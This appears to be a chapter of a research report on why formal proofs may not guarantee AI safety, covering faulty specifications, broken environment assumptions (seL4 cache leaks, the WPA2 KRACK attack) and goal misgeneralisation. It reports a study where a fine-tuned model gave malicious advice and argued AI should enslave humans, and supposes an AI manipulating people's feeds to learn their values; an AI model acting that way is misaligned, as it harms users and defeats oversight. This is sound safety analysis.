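Vacuity detection led them to the buffer error less directly, by warning them that some checks had become unreachable. They had at first assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed. When they changed the model so that requests could fail, one of the proofs broke, and its counterexample led them to the faulty definition. After they reported it, AWS reviewed all of its CBMC proofs and fixed many other problems.

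Vacuity detection also gives false alarms, because compilers sometimes copy a check into several places, some of which the program can never reach. It can miss vacuous checks too, because compilers delete code that can never run. And it can't find every kind of error. A code editor's warning led Priya and colleagues to an error they would otherwise have missed, a proof that made an assumption about the wrong kind of text string, and they don't know how many errors remain.

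These mistakes did no known harm, because programmers had written the library for practical use and tested it in the usual ways, with the proofs as an extra safeguard. Someone who grades AI-produced research by a formal goal because human judgement is unreliable would have fewer other checks if the goal were specified wrongly.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and has to keep working when messages go missing or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

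| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover crashed |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A server that crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

IronFleet's specification was too weak because it did not require a server to ignore duplicate requests. If a client asks the server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the counter should go up only by 1. IronFleet's code did ignore the second copy, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this protection off, the altered program still passed verification.

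IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They had aimed to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the system behaves as if a single computer handled the requests one at a time. They understood the term not to cover repeated requests. They said they had known about the gap, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this. Specialists disagreed about what a standard technical term required, and formal goals often depend on words with much less settled meanings, such as "harm" or "deceive".

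The other specification error was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. Anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. After finding the message, the program should have checked that the photo was there too, but it checked for the message again, so the check always passed.

The tool errors could make any specification worthless. IronFleet's build tool read only the first line of the verifier's report, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had crashed. It then accepted every program, including ones that asserted something false. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, and it includes even simple components like this build tool.

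None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the corresponding protocols, including at least one in each system. The comparison is rough, because those systems are larger and have far more users, but it suggests that the proofs worked well where the specification was right. A bug can survive in a verified component only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools have a matching fault that hides it.

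### A benchmark with 80 faulty specifications

CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER with AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

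Fifteen of these specifications used "and" where they needed "if". For example, a function that should return a list of *n* items could have the rule "if *n* is at least 0, the list has *n* items". If the rule is instead "*n* is at least 0 and the list has *n* items", no result can satisfy it when someone calls the function with *n* = −1. In 12 more specifications, missing parentheses changed the meaning. Another 21 precisely stated the wrong requirement because their writers had misinterpreted the English description.

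The agents did not find all of these errors by trying to prove programs correct. Of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or a faulty supporting definition, Claude still produced a verified program for 34. When the error weakened the specification, Claude succeeded in 13 of 17 cases, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so a failed proof is less likely to reveal the error.

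Other projects have found lower error rates. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports errors in the specifications or programs for 22 of 300 problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a manual inspection of verified programs in which about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. The rate depends on who writes the specifications and how carefully they check them.

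About 60% of CLEVER's faulty specifications contained slips in Lean notation, which Sosso and colleagues think automatic checks could catch. A formal goal for AI would get much more attention than a benchmark exercise, so its writers might well remove such slips. Misinterpretation is harder to prevent. In 13 further CLEVER problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. One description in the benchmark asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but does not say whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A definition of safe behaviour will leave much more room for disagreement than a date format does.

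### Which checks would work for a formal goal?

Engineers have several ways to look for errors in a specification, and they can repair it after release, as AWS did. People who write a formal goal may have few test cases that everyone agrees on and no working system to compare it with. If a powerful AI is already pursuing the goal, they may not be able to fix it. Using the goal only to grade research is safer, because people can correct the grades if they find an error in the goal before they rely on the research.

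The simplest check is to try the specification on one result it should accept and one it should reject. Both are necessary. A correct buffer could never have exposed AWS's weak definition, but a buffer with a capacity of 100 and no memory would have. Software can also generate large numbers of examples. Sosso and colleagues cite a project that used this method on CLEVER and flagged 18 problems, mostly with specifications that were too weak. Their own audit found 80 faulty specifications.

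Examples work well for checking limited safety properties. The welded cover was a counterexample to the stop-button rule, and neopentane was a counterexample to the definition of diamond. Examples are much less useful for a complete goal like QACI, because nobody can calculate its score for even one example, and people would often disagree about what the score should be.

Vacuity checks need only the statement and a mathematical model, so they suit formal goals better. A grader could require every AI-written proof to include a possible run in which someone presses the stop button. But that run must also be possible in the real world. People in the model may be able to press the button at any time even though the real button is in a locked room.

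To rule out contradictions, Sosso and colleagues suggest finding a witness, a program that provably meets the specification. The equivalent for a formal goal would be a simple imaginary agent that satisfies every condition. Soares and colleagues had no such agent for their shutdown conditions, because none of their proposals met all of them. That did not prove the conditions contradictory, but it was a good reason not to use them as a pass mark until someone found a witness.

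In mutation testing, engineers deliberately break a program that meets its specification and check whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that did this to IronFleet by altering conditions, blocking updates and removing statements at random. For three functions they chose, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests and still pass verification. Many attempts failed because IronFleet describes its behaviour at two levels, and a change at one level passes only with a matching change at the other.

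This method starts from a system that already meets the specification, and nobody has an advanced AI that provably meets a formal goal. Researchers can still use the method on toy agents. For example, they could change an agent that obeys its stop button so that it lets the button's wire decay, then check whether it still meets the formal goal. Random changes to a real neural network would be less informative, because most would make it generally worse without producing a recognisable safety fault. The researchers would have to choose the faults themselves, and would probably miss any they had not imagined.

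Engineers can also test a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and statements that should not. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with the specification of a simple counter. They proved that, under the combined specification, a single request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value, so something was missing. They recommend having people who did not write the specification design such tests.

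Proving consequences of a goal is probably the most useful method for formal goals, because it doesn't require a running system. In the off-switch game, for example, people who dislike the result about error-prone users can change the robot's goal before anyone builds the robot. AI provers could work out many such consequences of a proposed goal and show people the most surprising ones. For QACI, the most important consequence to prove would be that the formula finds the intended file.

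Finally, two groups can write specifications independently and compare them. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes *SpecVerify*, a tool that uses language models to turn written requirements into formal properties. About 79% of the properties it produced were logically equivalent to ones people had written by hand. The paper also identifies a human error in an earlier verification study.

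Disagreement between two specifications is more informative than agreement. In the CLEVER audit, agents wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the human-written ones. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 faulty problems that the audit had identified from Claude's runs. But in seven cases an agent proved its specification equivalent to a faulty one. In three of these, the agent had made the same mistake as the human author, and in two, both specifications relied on the same faulty definition.

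In the remaining two cases, no program could satisfy either specification. CLEVER counts *P* and *Q* as equivalent if exactly the same programs *f* satisfy both on every input *x*:

for every *f*: (for every *x*, *P*(*f*, *x*)) ⇔ (for every *x*, *Q*(*f*, *x*)).

If no program satisfies either *P* or *Q*, both sides of the statement are always false, so the statement is true whatever *P* and *Q* were supposed to mean. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing *P* and *Q* on each input separately, which would catch many such cases.

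*AuXSpec* contains stronger evidence that two versions can share an error. Each of its problems has a logical specification and a short program that decides whether a result meets it. For nine of 14 specification errors, the program had faithfully implemented the wrong specification, so proving that the two versions agreed did not reveal the error, and people found it only by reading.

A second, independently written version of a formal goal would be most useful for finding questions that its writers had not realised were open. Two teams that define "deceive" separately may disagree about whether an AI may stay silent when a user has misunderstood something, and someone then has to decide. If the teams agree, the only reason may be that they read the same philosophers or trained on the same data. PreDCA and QACI are harder to compare. Both should lead an AI to what its user values, but nobody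 can currently prove that they agree or find a specific action on which they differ.

Human readers found 21 of the 22 faulty problems in *AuXSpec*, so careful reading is still one of the best checks, though it works much better when there is little to read.

### Chlipala on complexity

Chlipala, writing about AI alignment in 2026, ranks complex specifications as the greatest risk because programmers add code to handle everything in the specification, and the proof then has to deal with both. He compares people to a complex legacy system, the kind that engineers dread having to describe exactly. Evolution never favoured people whose values were easy for a computer to represent.

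Complexity also grows faster than the number of things in the specification. Suppose a goal covers *N* concerns, such as honesty, privacy and obeying a stop button. They can conflict, for example when an honest answer would reveal someone's medical history. The number of pairs is

*N*(*N* − 1)/2.

Five concerns make 10 pairs, while 50 make 1,225. Chlipala describes this as about *N*² cases that the proof may have to cover. Some pairs will never interact, and AI provers may be able to handle the rest with little effort. But people, not provers, have to make choices such as whether privacy should override honesty in the medical case, and later check that the specification expresses those choices.

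Giving an AI the goal of finding out what people want doesn't avoid the problem. Chlipala points out that such an AI might manipulate people's social-media feeds to learn how they react, or keep them in simulated worlds to test one scenario after another. To forbid this, the goal must include rules for how the AI may behave before it has learned people's values, and those rules may be no easier to write than the values themselves.

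Formal grading can work very well when the specification is short and settled. In *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function*, Chlipala describes CryptOpt, a program that searches for faster cryptographic code by making small random changes, timing the results and keeping the fastest version. A formally verified checker then confirms that this version computes the same mathematical function as the original. The search doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects wrong results from any source, so an AI could suggest the changes instead. But the specification here was a mathematical function that people already agreed on. Chlipala warns that proving the wrong rule can leave people worse off, with a false sense of security.

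His proposed way out is to keep the complicated parts out of the specification that people have to trust. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains how engineers already do this with programming languages. Let *H* describe the computer hardware, *M* the meaning of the programming language, and *T* what the finished program should do. One proof establishes that the hardware and compiler implement the language correctly (*H* ⇒ *M*), and another that the program works if the language does (*M* ⇒ *T*). Together they give

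*H* ⇒ *T*.

The definition of the language, *M*, may be as long as a book, but it does not appear in the conclusion. If *M* is too strong to follow from *H*, the proof of *H* ⇒ *M* fails, and if it is too weak to imply *T*, the proof of *M* ⇒ *T* fails. For example, a program might be verified under a definition in which reading the 101st item in a list of 100 returns zero, and the compiler under one that allows any behavior in that case. Each proof could succeed separately, but the two could not be combined. An error in *M* that gets past both proofs does not affect whether *T* holds.

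Chlipala suggests that people could play the role in alignment that the programming language plays here. An advanced AI would build detailed models of people for its own use, and someone would prove that these models help it achieve a simpler goal that doesn't mention people, so nobody would have to check a formal description of human values. He accepts that people may not be clever enough to find such a goal, but thinks it is worth trying.

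The main difficulty is the top-level specification, *T*. Chlipala concedes that people still have to trust it, and Fonseca and colleagues made the same point about combining proofs in distributed systems. A proof's conclusion need not mention the programming language, because users care about what the program does. In alignment, users care about what happens to people. If *T* doesn't mention people, someone has to show that an AI satisfying *T* will also treat them well. A formal proof of that would need a definition of treating people well, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

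Chlipala replies by asking why an alignment specification should take its values from individual human beings, when life has many layers, from cells to whole societies. The question is reasonable, but an AI that served another layer at people's expense would not be aligned in the usual sense, even with a flawless proof that it met its specification.

The approach is more convincing for limited properties. The stop-button rule refers to a press of the button, but not to why someone pressed it or what they value. The theorems about debate model a person as an oracle that answers yes or no. These specifications are short because they leave out most of human psychology, and people can check them with the methods above. But they guarantee much less than a complete account of human values would.

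Chlipala also objects that engineers have so far verified computing systems by assuming they know exactly how the layer underneath behaves. But AI agents in the world will have to deal with uncertainty, and sometimes with machines whose owners are trying to defeat the agents.

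## When assumptions about the environment fail: evidence from verified software

A specification can be right and its proof correct, and the system can still fail because something around it behaves differently from what the proof assumed. Every proof about a working system has the form

*E* ⇒ *S*,

where *E* describes the environment and *S* describes what the system will do. As with the theorems that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the proof stops being useful if *E* is false.

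For a program on a laptop, *E* might include that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes, and that the memory keeps what programs put in it. These assumptions belong to the trusted base, along with the top specification, the proof checker and any unverified code the program relies on. Engineers can shrink the trusted base by verifying more components, such as the compiler, but a proof that the compiler is correct would need its own assumptions about the processor. Eventually the assumptions concern physical objects, so the trusted base never disappears.

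### CompCert: bugs around the proof

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can silently change what a correct program does. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states its theorem roughly like this: if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the assembly code (processor instructions written as text) behaves as the original program should.

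Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, compared the outputs, and investigated any compiler that disagreed with the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

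CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its front end, the unverified part that reads the C program and prepares it for the verified part. One made a program treat −1 as greater than 1, because CompCert compared the numbers as if neither could be negative.

Another problem was in CompCert's model of a processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for an offset, so the offset can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. Its developers had left the limit out of the model because they expected the assembler, a separate program that turns CompCert's output into machine code, to reject impossible values. The assembler did reject this one, so the false assumption in the model caused no wrong results.

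CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its verified middle part, which optimizes the code. They had found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found by 2022, and again none was in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, where unverified code expands shorthand instructions and prints the assembly text. In a version of CompCert for another processor, this step printed "and" when the verified part had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result. Few programs use that instruction, so the error went unnoticed until someone compiled randomly generated programs.

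Some false assumptions had done no harm yet. Several specifications omitted some of the registers (small storage slots in the processor) that an instruction overwrites. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on one of them, proved the new version correct and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

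The proof checker caused none of these problems. CompCert uses Coq, since renamed Rocq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that a developer would stumble on such a bug and prove something false without noticing. They blame most of CompCert's bugs on ordinary causes, such as a lack of systematic tests for the printing code. They suspect that specialists in logic pay too much attention to the foundations and too little to this kind of fault.

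### seL4: a proof that left out time

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers have proved that the C code meets its specification, and on some processors they have extended the proof to the binary code that runs. They have also proved that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data. According to the seL4 website, these results rule out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and undefined behaviour.

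The developers publish a list of what they take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or well behaved.
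- For the confidentiality proof, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers write that they know the last assumption is false. Their model covers stored data but leaves out time, and one program can learn about another by timing its own work. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose program X knows a secret and program Y isn't allowed to receive it. If X fills the cache, it pushes out Y's data, and Y's next reads take longer. X can send a 1 by filling the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone, and neither program breaks a rule about memory. A leak through a physical effect such as timing is called a side channel if accidental and a covert channel if deliberate.

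In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured this channel on seL4 and found that it carried 2,400 bits a second on one ARM processor. They reduced the rate to 25 bits a second by dividing one cache between the programs and clearing other parts of the processor's hidden state at each switch. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key could leak in about 41 seconds. The same kinds of defence had worked much better on processors a few generations older, so evidence about *E* can go out of date when the hardware changes.

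*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) describes a fuller defence. The kernel divides the caches it can divide, clears the rest when it switches programs, and waits until a fixed time has passed so that every switch takes equally long. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof of this defence is possible if the hardware obeys a stated contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) sets out to build such a proof on seL4's existing proofs.

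Work on time protection was still under way in September 2026. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the team had originally planned to make the kernel's model record every memory address that the kernel touches. Many older proofs depend on steps in which the model doesn't change, and the new record made it change in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained, so it had to change its approach. Adding something to the model of the environment can therefore undo a lot of finished work, although AI provers may make the repairs easier.

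Users can also break an assumption by installing an unverified configuration of the system. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations.

### WPA2: a gap between two proofs

WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi traffic. A laptop and a router start with a shared secret, usually from the Wi-Fi password, and exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to derive a fresh encryption key. After receiving the third message, the laptop installs the key (starts using it) and confirms this in the fourth. A separate encryption protocol then combines the key with a nonce, a "number used once", which starts at 0 and goes up by one with each message it encrypts.

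In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake, and others proved the encryption protocol secure. For more than a decade, attackers found no better approach than guessing passwords. Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, in 2017. An attacker who can intercept the messages does the following:

1. The attacker lets the third message through. The laptop installs the key, sets its nonce to 0 and sends the confirmation.
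2. The attacker blocks the confirmation, and the laptop begins to send encrypted data.
3. The router hears nothing, so it sends the third message again, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the nonce to 0. Its next messages reuse nonces that it has already used.

The encryption protocol turns the key and nonce into a string of bits, *k*, and combines it with the message using ⊕, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the laptop encrypts messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ with the same *k*, it sends

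*c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*.

The attacker combines the two and *k* cancels out:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

Suppose *m*₁ is 1010, *m*₂ is 0011 and *k* is 0110. The laptop sends 1100 and 0101, which combine to give 1001. An attacker who guesses that the first message was 1010 can combine it with 1001 to get 0011, the second message, without needing to learn the key.

The attack did not disprove either theorem. The handshake did keep the key secret, and the encryption protocol would have kept the messages secret if no nonce had repeated. But nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent repeats. Vanhoef (2017) made this point in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* to explain how the attack was possible despite the proofs. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) likewise describes the handshake and the encryption as separate mechanisms, so each was part of the other's environment.

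The official requirements would not have exposed the problem either. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* compares models of the vulnerable handshake with the security properties the Wi-Fi standard requires, and finds that the KRACK attacks violate none of them.

Informal reasoning about the repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that got around both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It included repeated messages, a power-saving mode and an attacker who could exploit a reused nonce. The paper first checks that the model reproduces the known attacks without the repairs, then proves that with certain newer repairs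 the keys stay secret and the handshake correctly identifies the two sides.

Researchers have since looked for similar gaps in WPA3, the successor to WPA2. *What a Mesh* (Metere, Lilli and colleagues, 2026) analyses both the messages exchanged in WPA3's authentication protocol and the states that each device goes through. Most earlier work had concentrated on the messages.

### Ariane 5: software in a faster rocket

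The Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight. Nobody had formally verified the software involved, but the accident shows how an assumption can become false when people reuse something that works.

Ariane 5's guidance equipment ran code from its predecessor, Ariane 4. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (De Florio, 2016) explains that the code stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew faster and the number overflowed. A backup guidance unit was running the same software and failed in the same way.

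A proof for Ariane 4 could have shown that the conversion never overflows if the stored velocity stays between −32,768 and 32,767. The theorem would also have been true for Ariane 5, but it would have helped only if someone had compared its condition with the new rocket's planned flight. De Florio emphasises that the original code had no way to store or check this assumption, so the information was lost.

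He finds the same pattern in the Therac-25, a radiation-treatment machine that killed or seriously injured several people. An earlier model ran software with hidden faults, but its hardware shut the machine down when they occurred. The Therac-25's designers removed those hardware safeguards and kept the software, which they believed had a good record. But the years of safe use were evidence about the software and the old hardware together.

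### Listing assumptions and checking them during use

People can make such failures less likely by stating each assumption openly so that others can challenge it. seL4's developers argue that with an explicit list, a reviewer has to check only a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Cock and colleagues knew which channels to measure partly because the kernel's proofs had already dealt with leaks through stored data.

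But a list contains only the assumptions that someone noticed. The developers of seL4 warn that the part of their argument about how the kernel itself uses memory depends on conditions they chose by hand, and that the proof checker can't detect whether they missed one. People had missed a condition of this kind in WPA2.

Another reply is to have software keep checking its assumptions against the facts while it runs, as De Florio proposes. For example, older memory chips mostly suffer errors in single bits, while some newer ones can lose all their data. Programmers could write a separate method of using memory for each type, and the system would identify its chips and select the right method. Ariane 5's software could similarly have checked each velocity before storing it.

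A monitor needs a safe response when a check fails. An office computer can stop and alert an engineer, but a rocket in flight needs another source of guidance, and Ariane 5's backup had the same fault. Some failures are also hard to detect. A monitor that checks only memory permissions will not detect two programs communicating through the cache.

Designers can sometimes arrange for a failed assumption to cause a harmless error. The stop-button proof in Report A, one of the three imaginary reports earlier, assumed that the button's signal always reaches the agent. The button could instead send a steady "keep running" signal that cuts off when someone presses the button, and the agent would halt whenever no signal arrived. A broken wire would then stop the agent instead of leaving it running.

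The new design has drawbacks. If the wire loses 1% of signals at random, the agent will stop without cause about once every 100 steps. It could wait until three signals in a row are missing, which would happen by chance only about once in a million sets of three, but then it would take up to three steps to obey a real press. The proof also needs the new assumption that nothing else can imitate the "keep running" signal, and designers would have to decide whether they would rather rely on that assumption.

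### Proving the layers together

End-to-end verification turns some assumptions into theorems. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala illustrates this with a lightbulb controlled over the internet. His project produced a single proof covering all the digital parts of the system, from the program down to the processor, which ran on a reconfigurable chip.

The layers connect like the hardware and programming language in Chlipala's earlier example, so only two specifications remain in the trusted base. The top one requires the lightbulb to obey the right commands, and the bottom one gives the meaning of the language engineers used to describe the processor. This approach would probably have exposed CompCert's incomplete lists of registers, because someone would have had to prove that the real instructions change no registers outside those lists. Likewise, anyone who tried to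 prove WPA2's handshake and encryption secure together would have found that they could not rule out a repeated nonce.

Chlipala's other example is a garage-door opener built on a Lego garage. Its proof covers only the software, including a cryptographic protocol meant to ensure that only the holder of a private key can open or close the door over the internet. Users still have to trust the top specification and the description of the hardware the software runs on. The proof does not protect against a thief who copies the key or lifts the door by hand.

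Proving more layers also doesn't help with a property that the top specification leaves out. seL4's proofs already extend from high-level security properties to binary code, but a longer chain of proofs that doesn't model time would still not rule out the cache leak.

The layers also have to be compatible. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, as saying that his team did not compile the kernel with CompCert because the two projects used different logics and he could not be certain that they made the same assumptions about C. His team instead used an ordinary compiler and an automatic tool to check that the compiler's output matched the kernel's source code. On processors that the tool supports, users do not have to trust the compiler.

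### How verified software compares with the rest

These failures are a poor argument for unverified software, which depends on most of the same assumptions and usually has bugs as well. Ge found that existing operating systems in general could not prevent timing leaks. A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory can cause both tested and verified programs to fail.

The evidence from compilers is especially useful because Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all of them. But their program generator, Csmith, did not produce programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and they designed it mainly to find errors in the middle part of a compiler, where CompCert's proof was strongest. Still, Monniaux and Boulmé report that many orders of magnitude fewer bugs have been found in CompCert's releases than in usual compilers. Similarly, Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed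 systems found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

Verification also helped with Wi-Fi, although the original proofs had missed the attack. Experts chose two sets of repairs by informal argument, and both failed. Cremers and colleagues then gave the first security argument for the repaired protocol that accounted for such attacks.

All these systems had expert developers and fairly stable specifications, and CompCert and seL4 are small by the standards of modern software. Their record supports using proofs to remove errors from the part of a system that people can describe exactly. It doesn't show how often the assumptions would hold for a much larger system that deals with the public.

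### A grade for the assumptions

A grader should therefore score a proof's assumptions as well as its theorem. If a correct theorem needs assumptions *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, then *S* can fail only when at least one of them fails. So

P(*S* fails) ≤ P(*E*₁ fails) + … + P(*E*ₙ fails).

This holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, so the grader doesn't have to work out how they are related. But each probability has to come from evidence about the environment where people will use the system.

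For Report A, that means testing the wire, which is much easier than testing a whole agent. A machine could press the button ten times a second and reach three million presses in about three and a half days. If none failed, testers could say with 95% confidence that the wire fails on at most about one press in a million. Running the full test with the agent that many times could be far too expensive.

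For each assumption, the grader should ask for:

- an exact statement of it, including the range of conditions in which the author expects it to hold;
- the evidence for it, with the date and the hardware or users involved;
- the margin between that range and the conditions of actual use;
- a way to detect its failure, and what the system will do then;
- an account of who could make it fail on purpose.

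The last item can change the score completely. A router may rarely lose a confirmation by accident, but an attacker can block every one. Where someone has a reason to break an assumption, the grader needs to use the probability that they can succeed instead of the rate of accidental failures.

The sum should also include an allowance for assumptions that nobody listed. Reviewers can't reliably calculate this allowance, but they can look for evidence that it is too low. They can check whether the model reproduces known failures, as Cremers and colleagues did, and have an independent team search for missing conditions. They could use the same checks on the world models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI.

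Grading reports on their assumptions can reverse their ranking. Suppose one report proves that a system causes harm in at most one in a million uses, but graders think there is a 10% chance that its main assumption is false. A second report proves a weaker limit of one in a thousand, and graders think there is a 1% chance that its assumption is false. If a false assumption could mean harm in every use, the chance of harm is at most about 10% for the first report and 1.1% for the second. The second should rank higher until someone finds better evidence for the first report's assumption.

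## The gap between a formal goal and a trained neural network

When engineers verify a program, they reason about code that somebody wrote to meet the specification. Developers instead produce a neural network by choosing a training process, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well. The finished network may have billions of weights whose purpose nobody knows.

Suppose an AI-written report proves that any agent that maximises a formal goal *U* will avoid harming people, and recommends a way of training models to pursue *U*. Even if the proof is correct, training may produce a network that pursues something else. People could try to prove that the trained network itself avoids harm, but it may be too large for such a proof. They would also have to define "harm" in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

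### Rewarding the right goal and getting another one

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still navigated skilfully to the end of the level, even when that meant missing the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend.

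There was nothing wrong with the specification, which rewarded agents for getting the coin. Write *C*(*ℓ*) for "the agent gets the coin in level *ℓ*" and *E*(*ℓ*) for "the agent reaches the end of level *ℓ*". In every training level,

*C*(*ℓ*) ⇔ *E*(*ℓ*),

so an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants to reach the end earn the same reward. Someone could prove that an agent that maximises reward on any level collects every coin it can reach. The theorem would be true, but it would describe the agent that wants coins, and training had produced the other one.

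Test scores can also obscure the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels ran straight past coins without seeking them out, yet it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

More varied training can fix this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. But the researchers already knew that the agents had confused the coin with the end of the level. For language models, nobody has a list of everything that coincided with good behaviour during training.

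Language models can also learn more from their training than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with undisclosed security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

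A proof that a training method yields a system satisfying *S* therefore needs an assumption about how networks generalise. A grader can ask for evidence for that assumption, but the evidence will come from situations that people have tested, and the formal goal was supposed to cover untested situations too.

### Proving a property of the finished network

A grader could avoid predicting the results of training by checking the network afterwards. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the task. The network computes a function *f*, and a verifier has to decide whether

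for every *x* in *X*, *ψ*(*f*(*x*)),

where *X* is a set of inputs and *ψ* is the property that the outputs should have. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. If a network correctly labels a picture as a stop sign, for example, it should give the same label to every picture that differs from the original by at most *ε* in each pixel.

Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each layer can produce. Suppose that the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Since *y*₁ and *y*₂ each lie between −2 and 2, a simple verifier concludes that *z* lies between −4 and 4. But *z* = 2*x*₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. The simple verifier therefore cannot prove that *z* never exceeds 3. A verifier that tracks how *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the same inputs can prove this,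 but it uses more memory and time.

If the ranges are still too wide, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of these at once. But researchers proved, by translating 3-SAT problems into networks, that the general problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

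Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what the best tools could do in July 2026. The competition's networks included these:

| Network | Parameters (mostly weights) | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a region of possible inputs |
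| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules for given ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted settings stay close enough to the grid's limits |
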